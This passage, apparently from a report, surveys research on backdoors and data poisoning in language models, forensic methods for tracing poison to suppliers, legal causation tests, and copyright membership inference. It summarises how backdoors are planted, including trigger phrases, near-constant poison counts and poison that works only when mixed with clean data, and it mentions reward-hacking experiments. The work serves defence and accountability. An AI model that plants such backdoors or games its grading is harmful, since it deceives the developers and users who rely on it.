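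Retraining could settle some of these disputes, but it takes a lot of computing even for small models. Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 hours on graphics processors to train 270 models with different sentences removed from the training data, and those models were thousands of times smaller than the largest chatbots. A developer and a claimant might agree to experiment on a small stand-in instead, but they could still argue over whether it was good enough. Both could find support in Dai's paper, which cites evidence that training data affects small and large models in similar ways, but also Grosse's finding that the most influential text for larger models shares fewer words with the query.

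## Tracing a backdoor to the documents that planted it

A model can usually learn an ordinary fact from many different sentences, so it is hard to prove that any particular ones mattered. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences behind a set of facts, accuracy fell by less than four points. A backdoor depends on far fewer examples. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models on 5,000 instructions with answers. In 250 of them, the instruction contained a short trigger and the answer had a different tone. When the researchers put the trigger into new instructions, the models changed their tone more than 99% of the time, while copies trained on clean data never did.

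A backdoor is also easier to investigate because its effect can be isolated. The company with the leaking chatbot can ask the same question with and without the odd phrase, and it can be fairly sure that ordinary customer-service documents did not teach the model to hand over records. Someone tracing the source of ordinary knowledge has neither advantage. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on a synthetic encyclopedia and tried to identify which documents supported a given answer. The collection included decoys on the same topics with the crucial facts removed. On average, the best existing search method found 37.3% of the right documents in its top ten results, and their own method found 52.2%.

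### A nearly constant number of documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, to plant a backdoor. Larger models seemed safer because that percentage of their training data would be an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

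The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and changing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These backdoors were simple, and a more complicated behaviour, such as handing over customer records, might take more documents to teach than producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start of training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

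Even so, the result is a serious problem for any rule that allocates responsibility by volume. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Suppose the backdoor causes £1 million of damage. If every supplier pays in proportion to the tokens it provided, the one who planted the documents owes £35 for the smaller model and about £1.60 for the larger one, and suppliers of harmless text pay the rest. The culprit's bill also shrinks as the developer adds clean data, although the damage stays the same.

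Splitting the damage among suppliers by their number of poisoned documents would avoid charging innocent suppliers, but it would not measure each supplier's effect, because 100 documents did not produce two fifths of a backdoor. Leave-one-out effects also fail here, as they did for two publishers' copies of one novel. If two suppliers each deliver 250 documents with the same trigger, either set is enough to plant the backdoor, so each supplier can correctly say that the chatbot would have leaked without its documents. The company can prove an effect claim only against the two together.

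### Eliminating the innocent data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, built the first tool for tracing a poisoned model's mistake back to its training data. They designed it for classifiers, which sort inputs such as images or computer files into categories. The investigator needs the model, the whole training set and one input that the attack caused the model to misclassify.

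The tool works by elimination. For each training example, it computes a gradient that indicates how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that example, and it uses these gradients to sort the examples into two clusters. It then makes a copy of the model and trains it to forget one cluster, by giving every category the same probability on those examples while keeping its answers on the rest. If the copy is at least as confident in the mistaken answer as the original model was, the tool discards the cluster as harmless. It splits the remaining examples again and continues until it can discard nothing more, then treats the examples that are left as the suspected poison.

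In one attack on an image classifier, the average loss on the mistaken answer was 0.09. Making the model forget an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, so the model became slightly more confident in its mistake. Making it forget a poisoned cluster raised the loss to 6.91. Tracing simple attacks like this one took no more than four rounds of elimination, while tracing a subtler attack on the same kind of classifier took about 11 on average.

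Shan and colleagues tested the tool on nine combinations of attack and dataset. In each, at least 98.4% of the examples it picked out were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. For one attack, they also found that the poisoned examples it missed had mostly done little harm. Repeating the attack without those examples lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they left out the same number of poisoned examples at random.

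An influence function did much worse. Its precision and recall were below 69% on a classifier trained on 50,000 small images, and it had not finished after 15 days on a much larger image collection. Shan and colleagues attribute this to poisoned examples working as a group. One alone may have very little effect, so a method that scores examples one at a time can easily miss it.

But their own results came from favourable conditions. In several tests, 10% of the training data was poisoned, about 60,000 times the proportion in Souly's largest models. The tool also requires the full training set.

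*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) studies how to find the training files that led a programming assistant to suggest malicious code. One baseline uses a language model to judge whether a group of files includes a responsible one, then narrows the group down to single files. This may be a good way to find leads, but a language model's judgement of a file is not evidence of the file's effect during training.

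### Why ordinary gradients missed the poison

Li and colleagues then tested whether attribution methods could find the 250 poisoned examples among their 5,000 training examples. They gave each method a triggered instruction with the model's response, and measured what share of the 250 highest-ranked training examples were poisoned. Random choice would give 5%. Influence functions and other methods that use the gradients of the weights scored between 4% and 8%. The researchers' own method scored at least 99.7%.

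They give several reasons why the older methods failed. The effect of one example is spread thinly over billions of weights, so the useful signal is weak compared with the noise. Gradient size also depends on the answer's length, so an example with a short answer can get a high score regardless of its content. In this test, the poisoned examples were also very similar to the clean ones, apart from the trigger and the changed tone.

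The new method uses the model's representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it reads a text. For each training example, it takes the representation at the end of the instruction, which summarises what the model has read. It also takes a gradient at the first token of the answer, which indicates how the representation there would have to change to make that answer more likely. It joins the two lists and compares the result with a list computed the same way for the unwanted response. Each list has a few thousand numbers instead of billions, and they are more closely related to what the text says.

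This also makes the method fast. In a related test where the poisoned examples were harmful answers, the method took about 22 minutes on a model with 7 billion weights, while influence functions took about 20 hours. On a model with 70 billion weights, 98.5% of the method's top 100 examples were poisoned, and influence functions ran out of memory.

The older methods did work in some cases. When the poison consisted of false facts, such as the wrong chemical symbol for silver, between 60% and 98% of the top ten examples from influence functions were poisoned. An expert who had seen these results could easily trust the methods too much in a backdoor case.

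However, Li and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary text search. Their trigger was a fixed string, so anyone who knew it could probably have found the poison by searching for it. The company with the leaking chatbot knows the odd phrase and should try this first. But a search can fail if the poisoned documents use different words. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods. Some of these models responded to a politician's name that did not appear in the training data. The poisoned examples had referred to the same person in other ways.

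A high score from Li's method also only measures similarity. To prove that the suspected documents caused the leak, the company would still have to retrain the model without them and check whether the leak had gone. Retraining is affordable with a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples.

### Larger datasets and less specific harm

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when nobody has planted anything and no example looks harmful. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026) looked for the examples responsible by comparing each one's gradient with the gradients of unsafe responses. To save time, they computed gradients only for the last four blocks of layers and left out the curvature correction that influence functions use. They could then process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

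They first tested the method on a case where they knew which data was to blame. They took two models that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect that Kowal and colleagues also studied, and scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar secure ones. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scores higher 86.5% of the time for one model and 60.4% of the time for the other.

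The researchers then took a standard fine-tuning dataset, removed the 20% of examples most closely aligned with unsafe responses, and trained several models on the rest. An automated attack designed to get past the models' refusals succeeded up to 22% less often. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems and records of software tools failing.

This is useful to a developer, who loses little by discarding some harmless examples, but it would be a very poor reason to sue the people who wrote the arithmetic problems. The experiment removed nearly 188,000 examples together, so it does not establish that any one contributor's examples did harm. Reddy and colleagues use their scores only to rank examples and do not claim to estimate how much each one changed the model.

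Pretraining, the first stage of training, involves far more data. If GPT-4's reported 13 trillion tokens came in documents of the same average length as the poisoned ones in Souly's study, there would be about 7.7 billion documents. At the speed Reddy and colleagues achieved, eight processors would need about 11 months to score them all, and a thousand would need less than three days. Scoring would take longer for a larger model, but a big developer could probably afford it.

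False alarms are a harder problem. If a method found all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged just one innocent document in a million, it would flag about 7,700 innocent ones in a corpus of 7.7 billion. Only about 3% of the flagged documents would be poisoned. No method described here has come close to demonstrating such a low error rate on pretraining data. Checking the flagged documents by retraining would also mean repeating the most expensive stage of development.

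### When only the model is left

A company may have bought its chatbot from a developer that has deleted the training data or refuses to disclose it. Hughes and colleagues studied what an investigator can still do with the weights and an idea of which behaviour to look for.

Their simplest method was to try about 24,000 random tokens as possible triggers, each on about 150 prompts, and rank them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The researchers had added the real trigger to the list, and it came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. This shows that a trigger often stands out once an investigator tries it, but recognising a trigger this way is much easier than finding one. Methods that tried to construct a trigger by optimisation never found the planted one.

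A string that produces the behaviour may also have nothing to do with poisoning, since many models misbehave when given odd input. In one model, 97% of the random candidates produced the wrong answer, so it meant nothing that the real trigger ranked first. Hughes and colleagues found that a measurement based on curvature could filter out most of these false triggers. They warn, however, that evidence that a string can elicit the behaviour doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

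*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poisoning that has no trigger phrase. The poisoned model inserts the attacker's content whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing a short dialogue. The detection method compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, finds the tasks on which the two differ most, and looks for text that recurs in the fine-tuned model's responses but not in the base model's. In tests on 216 poisoned models, the method worked best where the poisoning was strongest.

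An investigator using this method might learn, for example, that the chatbot keeps recommending a particular brand of printer. That would make the manufacturer a suspect, but an enthusiastic customer could just as easily have written the documents.

Neither approach recovers the poisoned documents. Hughes and colleagues mention a method that sometimes can, because models may memorise their poisoned examples, but it assumes that every poisoned prompt began with the same fixed phrase. Even a complete document recovered from the weights would not normally include the name of the supplier who delivered it.

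### From the document to the supplier

Once the company has found the documents, it needs to connect them to someone. Shan and colleagues explain that this requires combining a traceback tool with records of where the data came from. The records may identify the supplier or reveal a weak point where an outsider got in. Training data often passes through several collectors, labellers and brokers, so the company's immediate supplier may be only the last of them.

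A source log records where each document came from and when. The company can also compute a hash of each file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. If the hash computed on arrival matches the one computed just before training, the company can show that the poison was already there when the file arrived. This matters because, as Shan and colleagues point out, an attacker might break into the server after the company has checked the data. If the supplier also signs the hash with a private cryptographic key, it can't easily deny having sent the file.

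The supplier could still accuse one of the company's own engineers of training the model on something else. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for this. After each training step, the engineer reports the new weights and the batch of data used. An auditor starts from the weights before that step, repeats the step with the reported batch for only the last layer or layers, and compares the result with the reported weights. If they differ by more than honest runs normally do, the auditor rejects the step. Each check takes about a third as long as a training step.

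The check would not detect poison in the reported batch itself, so passing it would tend to clear the engineer but not the supplier. But Seddik and colleagues tested it only on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, with at least 10% of a batch poisoned. A few planted documents scattered through a pretraining set would be much harder to detect.

Good source records can also make the search easier. Suppose a supplier provided one in every thousand documents in the pretraining example. By chance, about eight of the 7,700 false alarms would be among its documents. If all 250 poisoned documents came from that supplier, it would have far more flagged documents than chance would explain, even though most of the flagged documents in the whole set were not poisoned.

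*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to score data owners instead of individual documents. The owners are organisations, such as hospitals, that train a model together without showing each other their data. *UTrace* stores compressed gradients at several points during training, so it can trace a mistake later even if the owners have deleted their data. When the model makes a suspicious mistake, it scores each owner's examples by comparing their gradients with the gradient for that mistake. It then averages each owner's highest scores, because an average over all the examples would hide a few poisoned ones.

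The researchers tested this with ten owners and an image classifier. They set the accusation threshold so that an innocent owner would exceed it about one time in a thousand. They also tested an older approach, which makes the model approximately forget one owner's data at a time and checks whether the mistake goes away. The table gives the percentage of guilty owners that each approach identified.

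| Type of poisoning | Gradient scores, one guilty owner | Gradient scores, four guilty owners | Forgetting one owner, one guilty | Forgetting one owner, four guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, wrongly labelled images | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong labels for one subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Backdoor, correctly labelled images | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |
| Mistake on a chosen image | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |

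Both approaches did well on the simple backdoor, although forgetting one owner at a time produced more false accusations there than the threshold was supposed to allow. On the other attacks, both identified a much smaller proportion of the guilty owners when there were four. Part of the reason is that several owners can supply the same poison, like the two suppliers who each delivered 250 documents. Rose and colleagues show that in an idealised model, even perfect removal of one owner's data fails completely if a second owner has supplied the same poison. Gradient scores avoid this problem because an example's score, for given weights, does not depend on how many copies of it there are.

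In the last row of the table, the owner with the highest gradient score was always guilty, even when four owners were guilty, but the scores were often too low for an accusation. Rose and colleagues chose a strict threshold because a false accusation could have legal consequences for the owner. A civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, so it might give some weight to this ranking, especially alongside other evidence. It would need to know how often the top-ranked owner is innocent when poisoning did not cause the mistake. The person who reports the mistake may also be trying to incriminate somebody, a risk that Rose and colleagues leave to other security measures.

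*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar situation, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. In both cases the contributors are known. But a developer that collects text from the public web often knows only a page's address, and the site's owner may not have written the text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. A log that listed Wikipedia as the source would be accurate but would not identify who made the edit.

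A commercial supplier could likewise have collected the poisoned documents from the web in good faith. Its signature proves that it sent them, but not that it wrote them or knew what they would do. The company could use a contract to make the supplier responsible in advance for any poison in the data it delivers, whoever wrote it. The company would then have to prove that the documents came from the supplier and caused the leak, but not that the supplier knew about the poison.

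## Poisoned data that works only when mixed with clean data

Before using each supplier's data, a company might fine-tune a copy of the model on that data alone and look for bad behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues describe poisoned data that could pass this test and still plant a backdoor once the company mixed it with clean data. They named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

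### Number lists that taught a model German

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model. The researchers told one copy, the teacher, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept an answer only if it was a plain list of integers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. (Other researchers had already found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output is unrelated to the trait.) The same model without the German instruction wrote the clean lists, for users with other names or no name.

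The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on the poisoned lists, either alone or mixed with clean ones. They gave each copy ten ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story. They tried each prompt with the name Michael, with each of four other names, and with no name.

| Training examples | German answers when the prompt named Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned | 0% |
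| 5,000 poisoned, trained for as many steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned | at most 4.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean | 72.0% |
| 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean | 18.0% |
| 400 poisoned and 100,000 clean | 0% |

The second and third rows show that neither longer training nor more poisoned data explains the result. In the main experiment, the models never answered in German when the prompt named someone else. When the researchers deleted the names from all the training examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had been above 90%.

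They also kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the proportion of poison. The rate was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison, and fell to 0% when every example was poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate was 36.7% with 30% poison and peaked with 35% poison, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

The poison worked only when the clean data resembled it. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the model never answered in German. For the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, by contrast, a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

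### Bird names, reward hacking and handwritten digits

The same thing happened when no teacher model wrote the poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues made 600 examples in which Michael asks for a bird species and the answer is an outdated name from an 1838 book. Models trained only on these gave Michael answers that read as if they came from the 19th century at most 10.0% of the time on other subjects. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice got names from the same book that are still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google.

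An AI judge produced these figures, and it was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted in related runs and found a consistent 19th-century character in only 55.5% of them. Much of the rest contained archaic fragments, which also appeared only in answers to Michael, so the backdoor was real even if the percentages are too high.

Another experiment used reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly. In one example, a user asks for a definition and says it will be scored by its proportion of technical words, and the assistant replies with little more than a string of them. Each poisoned example came with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers use such instructions, called inoculation prompts, to stop bad behaviour from spreading to situations where nobody has asked for it.

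After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when the prompt included the instruction, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When 80% of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. One of those answers told a worried relative that button batteries are safe to swallow and advised waiting. With an ordinary instruction instead, the rate stayed at 4.5%. Every training set had 970 examples, so longer training cannot explain the difference.

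The last experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7, and the training set also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. That rose to 60.5% when the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. But a company testing this poison alone would have noticed a problem, because without those 9,000 images the network also classified 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7s.

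It is not yet clear how often this happens outside such experiments. Clarke and colleagues constructed the poison themselves, used two small language models, and in nearly all runs trained a small add-on instead of all the weights. They did not test pretraining. Clean data was also not always needed. About 50,000 poisoned number lists taught Gemma the backdoor on their own, and examples of risky financial advice alone made a model misbehave. The result also depended on the update rule used in training. With plain gradient descent, the simple rule used in the one-weight model, Gemma never learned to answer Michael in German.

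### Why clean data can strengthen the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small ridge regression, a method that fits a formula to data while penalising large coefficients. The formula has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Let t be the part of the German trait that the fit assigns to the task, and g the part it assigns to the trigger. Poisoned examples have both features and should give a total of 1. Clean examples have only the task and should give 0. If there are P poisoned examples and C clean ones, and the clean tasks are otherwise identical to the poisoned ones, the fit minimises

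P × (1 − t − g)² + C × t² + a × t² + c × g²

The first two terms are errors on the training examples, and the last two are penalties. The researchers assume a is much smaller than c. A network represents the task much more strongly than it does a single name, so it can use the task to produce the same change in its answers with a smaller adjustment to its weights. For illustration, they set a to 50 and c to 1,500.

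With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the penalty for assigning the whole trait to the task is 50, compared with 1,500 for assigning it to the trigger. The fit therefore assigns the trait almost entirely to the task. But someone chatting with the model mentions Michael without asking for a list of numbers, so only g affects the answer, and g is close to zero.

With 100,000 clean examples, assigning the trait to the task would cost 100,050, because it would give the wrong result on every clean list. The trigger still costs 1,500 and is now much the cheaper explanation. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

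g = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + C))

| | Part assigned to the task (t) | Part assigned to the trigger (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned, no clean | 0.96 | 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03 |
| 5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean | 0.01 | 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) = 0.76 |

The formula also shows why a minimum amount of poison is necessary. With 500 poisoned examples, g cannot exceed 0.25, however much clean data there is.

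Measurements inside two of the trained models fit this account. The researchers measured how far training had shifted each model's internal state towards German, as a percentage of the shift that the German instruction itself produces. In a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was about 14% for Michael and 7% for other names, too small to change the answers. In the model trained on the mixture, it was about 82% for Michael and very small for other names. However, the regression predicts that no amount of poison will work alone, and Gemma's results contradict that. Clarke and colleagues call it a simplified hypothesis.

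### What happens when someone removes the clean data

Clarke and colleagues did not study disputes between suppliers, but their results imply that a removal test can implicate an innocent supplier. Suppose one supplier delivered the 5,000 poisoned lists and another, who knew nothing about them, delivered the 100,000 clean ones. The model would answer Michael in German only if it were trained on both sets. Each supplier's leave-one-out effect is therefore the full 72 percentage points, the same for the innocent supplier as for the poisoner.

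If ten innocent suppliers had each delivered 10,000 clean lists, removing any one supplier's data would probably make almost no difference. In the regression, g would fall only from 0.760 to 0.759. Whether a clean supplier seems responsible depends on how many others sold the same kind of data.

Scores for single examples can also mislead by pointing to the wrong supplier. In the regression with 100,000 clean lists, removing one poisoned list lowers g about 400 times as much as removing one clean list, so ranking the lists by their effect would correctly put the poison first. With only 1,000 clean lists, g is still 0.37, but removing one clean list lowers it about 23 times as much as removing one poisoned list. An expert who used the same ranking would accuse the innocent supplier, although the poisoner had done the same thing in both cases. These ratios depend on the illustrative penalties,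 and nobody has checked them on a real model.

For the same reason, we can't attribute a fixed share of the backdoor to the poison. The same 5,000 poisoned lists produced a rate of 0% or 72% depending on what data other people supplied. The whole rise comes when we add the second of the two datasets, whether that is the poison or the clean data.

Clarke and colleagues warn that auditing data in isolation can miss harm that appears only in a mixture. A company could instead mix each supplier's data with its own data of the same kind before testing. But its test questions would also have to include the trigger, the name Michael, which nobody would have reason to suspect.

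### Four legal tests for joint causes

Courts often deal with harm that has several causes. They usually start with the but-for test, which they use to decide whether a particular candidate was necessary for a particular outcome (Robertson, 2009). In the House of Lords' *Chester v. Afshar* (2004), Lord Bingham wrote that this test is incomplete. He considered it occasionally too restrictive and more often "too expansive".

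Poisoned data can produce both errors. The test is too restrictive for the two suppliers who each delivered 250 documents with the same trigger, because neither of them meets it. It is too expansive in the German experiment, where the clean lists were as necessary as the poisoned ones.

The NESS test deals with the first error. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, proposed that a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that actually existed. *Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016) gives the example of two fires that merge and destroy a house, when either would have destroyed it alone. Neither fire passes the but-for test. But the first fire, together with oxygen, fuel and the wind, is enough to destroy the house, and those other conditions would not be enough without it. The same is true of the second fire, so both fires are causes, and by the same reasoning so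 are both poisoners.

The NESS test also counts more innocent suppliers as causes. Suppose the backdoor needs the poison and at least 30,000 clean lists, and ten suppliers delivered 10,000 each. Any three of them, together with the poisoner, form a sufficient set in which each is necessary. All ten are therefore causes under the NESS test, although none passes the but-for test. The UK Supreme Court used a similar example in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), an insurance case about the pandemic. If twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough, it seems right to call each person's push a cause. The NESS test describes the training run more accurately than the but-for test, but it gives the company a longer list of people and no reason to sue one rather than another.

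English courts sometimes accept proof that the defendant's wrong made a material contribution to the harm, meaning one that was more than trivial. The clean lists would easily meet that description. The House of Lords went further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002). The claims concerned workers who had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after more than one employer had wrongly exposed them to it. Nobody could establish which exposure had caused the disease, but the court held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk.

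In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament quickly reversed that for mesothelioma, so a victim can now recover full damages from any one of the employers. In 2011, the UK Supreme Court restated the rule as applying to people who had exposed the victim "in breach of duty". That condition excludes the clean suppliers, even though their lists raised the risk of a backdoor from almost nothing.

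The difficulty in *Fairchild* was also different, because the claimants did not know whose dust had harmed them, whereas in the German experiment we know that the poisoned and clean lists worked together. The rule would be more useful if several suppliers had supplied poisoned data and nobody could tell whose had changed the model's behaviour. A court might still refuse to apply it to software. According to the Law Gazette's *Personal injury law*, Lord Nicholls wanted judges to relax the usual standard only exceptionally and with "considerable restraint".

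The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) introduced market-share liability. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and after so many years she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. By four votes to three, the court held that she could sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay damages in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. The dissenting justices objected that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in her injury.

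If liability for the lists were divided by volume, the poisoner would pay for only 4.8% of the damage, and its share would shrink as added clean data strengthened the backdoor. Dividing liability by market share worked for DES because the pills were interchangeable. A maker with 20% of the market had presumably caused about 20% of the injuries, so over many lawsuits it would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. Shares can't average out this way for a single backdoor that needs two kinds of data.

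The court in *Sindell* was also choosing between an innocent plaintiff and *negligent* defendants. It built on *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters had fired carelessly towards the plaintiff and each had to prove that the shot was not his. If only one of two suppliers had poisoned its data, that rule would not apply, because the other had not been careless.

### How fault picks out the poisoner

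All of these tests treat the clean lists as a cause, or would assign liability for them, unless a court first asks who did something wrong. Wright argues in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001) that the question of wrongful conduct comes before causation and frames it. He and Puppe add that the *wrongful aspect* of the conduct must have caused the injury.

A court should therefore want the expert to replace a supplier's lists with the ones the supplier should have delivered, instead of removing them. The runs with no poison show that replacing the poisoned lists with ordinary ones removes the backdoor. The clean supplier already delivered what it should have, and swapping its lists for other clean ones of the same kind would leave the backdoor in place.

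The poisoner might argue that its data was harmless until the company mixed it with other data. Wright and Puppe describe a limit on liability for harm that occurred only because another, highly unexpected cause intervened. Mixing data from several suppliers is normal practice, so this defence looks weak, especially if the poisoner was counting on the mixing.

Fault is much harder to find if the poisoning was an accident. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a developer could produce the effect unintentionally by training a model on the outputs of several specialised models, one of which has an unwanted trait. The causal evidence would look the same as in a deliberate attack, but perhaps nobody would have been careless. If a contract made suppliers liable for any data that contributed to a backdoor, suppliers of clean data would be liable too. It would be better for the contract to specify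 how suppliers may produce their data and which records they must keep.

Fault does not help to choose between contributors when a novelist wants payment. Suppose a chatbot uses her invented slang only when someone asks for a story in her style, because thousands of other detective novels taught it that most criminals speak differently. Removing either her books or all the others might end that behaviour, and none of the writers did anything wrong. If the developer copied all the books unlawfully, it has to pay because it is at fault, but its fault does not determine how to divide the money among the writers.

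## Copyright cases: is the work in the training set, and in the model?

The novelist can avoid the problem of joint causes by suing over the copying itself. A developer that copies her book into a training set without permission may infringe her copyright whether or not the book changes the model. She has to prove that the book was in the training set (an inclusion claim) or that the model contains a copy of it (a presence claim). Several courts have ruled on one or the other.

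### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

In July 2023 a Hungarian news site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Somebody later asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to summarise the article. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, recounts that Gemini described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and reported critics' fears for the environment. The article contained none of this. (Gemini also gave the pool's volume as 1,000 cubic metres, though a pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875.)

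The site's owner, Like Company, sued Google, claiming that Google had trained Gemini on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them in its answers. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two of them about training.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026. He found nothing to support the assumption that Like Company's articles had been used to train Gemini, so he considered the training questions hypothetical and advised the Court not to answer them (Szpunar, 2026). His second reason, which would not affect the novelist, was that Like Company relied on press publishers' special right over the online use of their publications, not on copyright, and he did not regard training as an online use.

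The dolphin summary could not prove that Gemini was trained on the article, because Gemini can search the web while it answers. In this process, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches relevant pages and adds them to the prompt. The user had named both the website and the story, so Gemini could have found the article that way without having trained on it. The summary also invented a pool, which suggests that Gemini may not have relied on the article's text at all.

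Like Company's articles were freely available online, and developers train on enormous amounts of public text, so Google quite possibly used them, but a claimant needs evidence about her own work. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, an earlier commentary, accepted that Gemini's training data included a lot of copyright material from the internet, but called the connection between training and the facts of this case "spurious at best".

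The opinion does not bind the Court. The judges were then beginning their deliberations and would give judgment later, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release of the same day, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

### Why a membership test is hard to trust

The best evidence that a work was in the training set is usually the developer's own records, which a court can order it to disclose. Thomson Reuters, Getty Images and the German music collecting society GEMA did not need a statistical test when they sued AI developers, because the developer admitted using the works or other evidence suggested that it had. A novelist who wants to know whether she has a case may have to start by testing the model.

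Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training set. The simplest version measures the model's loss on a text. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was one of them. But the loss is also low on predictable prose, such as a legal notice, whether or not the model trained on it. Better tests try to correct for this, for instance by comparing the loss with another model's loss on the same text.

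Membership inference tests work poorly on the data used to pretrain language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried several on models whose training data was public, and in most settings the tests did barely better than guessing. A model may see each text only once among billions, which leaves little trace. Many texts outside the training set also overlap heavily with texts in it, as news reports of the same event do.

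In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Zhang, Das and colleagues object to using such tests in court, even if the tests improve. They argue that a claimant has to establish the false positive rate, which is how often the test would indicate that a developer had used her book when it had not. To measure this rate, she would need to run the test on models trained like the developer's but without her book. She doesn't know what else was in the training set, and she couldn't afford to train the models if she did.

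Researchers have often checked a membership test for false positives by running it on texts published after the developer finished collecting data, which cannot have been in the training set. But a 2026 book mentions different politicians and gadgets from a 2015 book, so a test that flags the older one and clears the newer one may only be detecting their age. Even if the developer had left out the 2015 book, a model trained on thousands of others from the same period might predict its language just as well. Duan and colleagues traced some apparent successes of membership tests to such differences in date.

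In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained many reference models, which the novelist can't do. These models had up to 1 billion weights and were trained on different samples of a known collection of web text, so the researchers could compare a model's behaviour on a text with that of models that had and had not seen it. This improved the test for whether a text was in the training set. But in practical settings, when given one text from the training set and one from outside it, the test ranked the training text higher less than 70% of the time.

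A weak test might still be useful alongside other evidence, but a judge needs a credible false positive rate to decide how much weight to give it.

### Markers chosen at random

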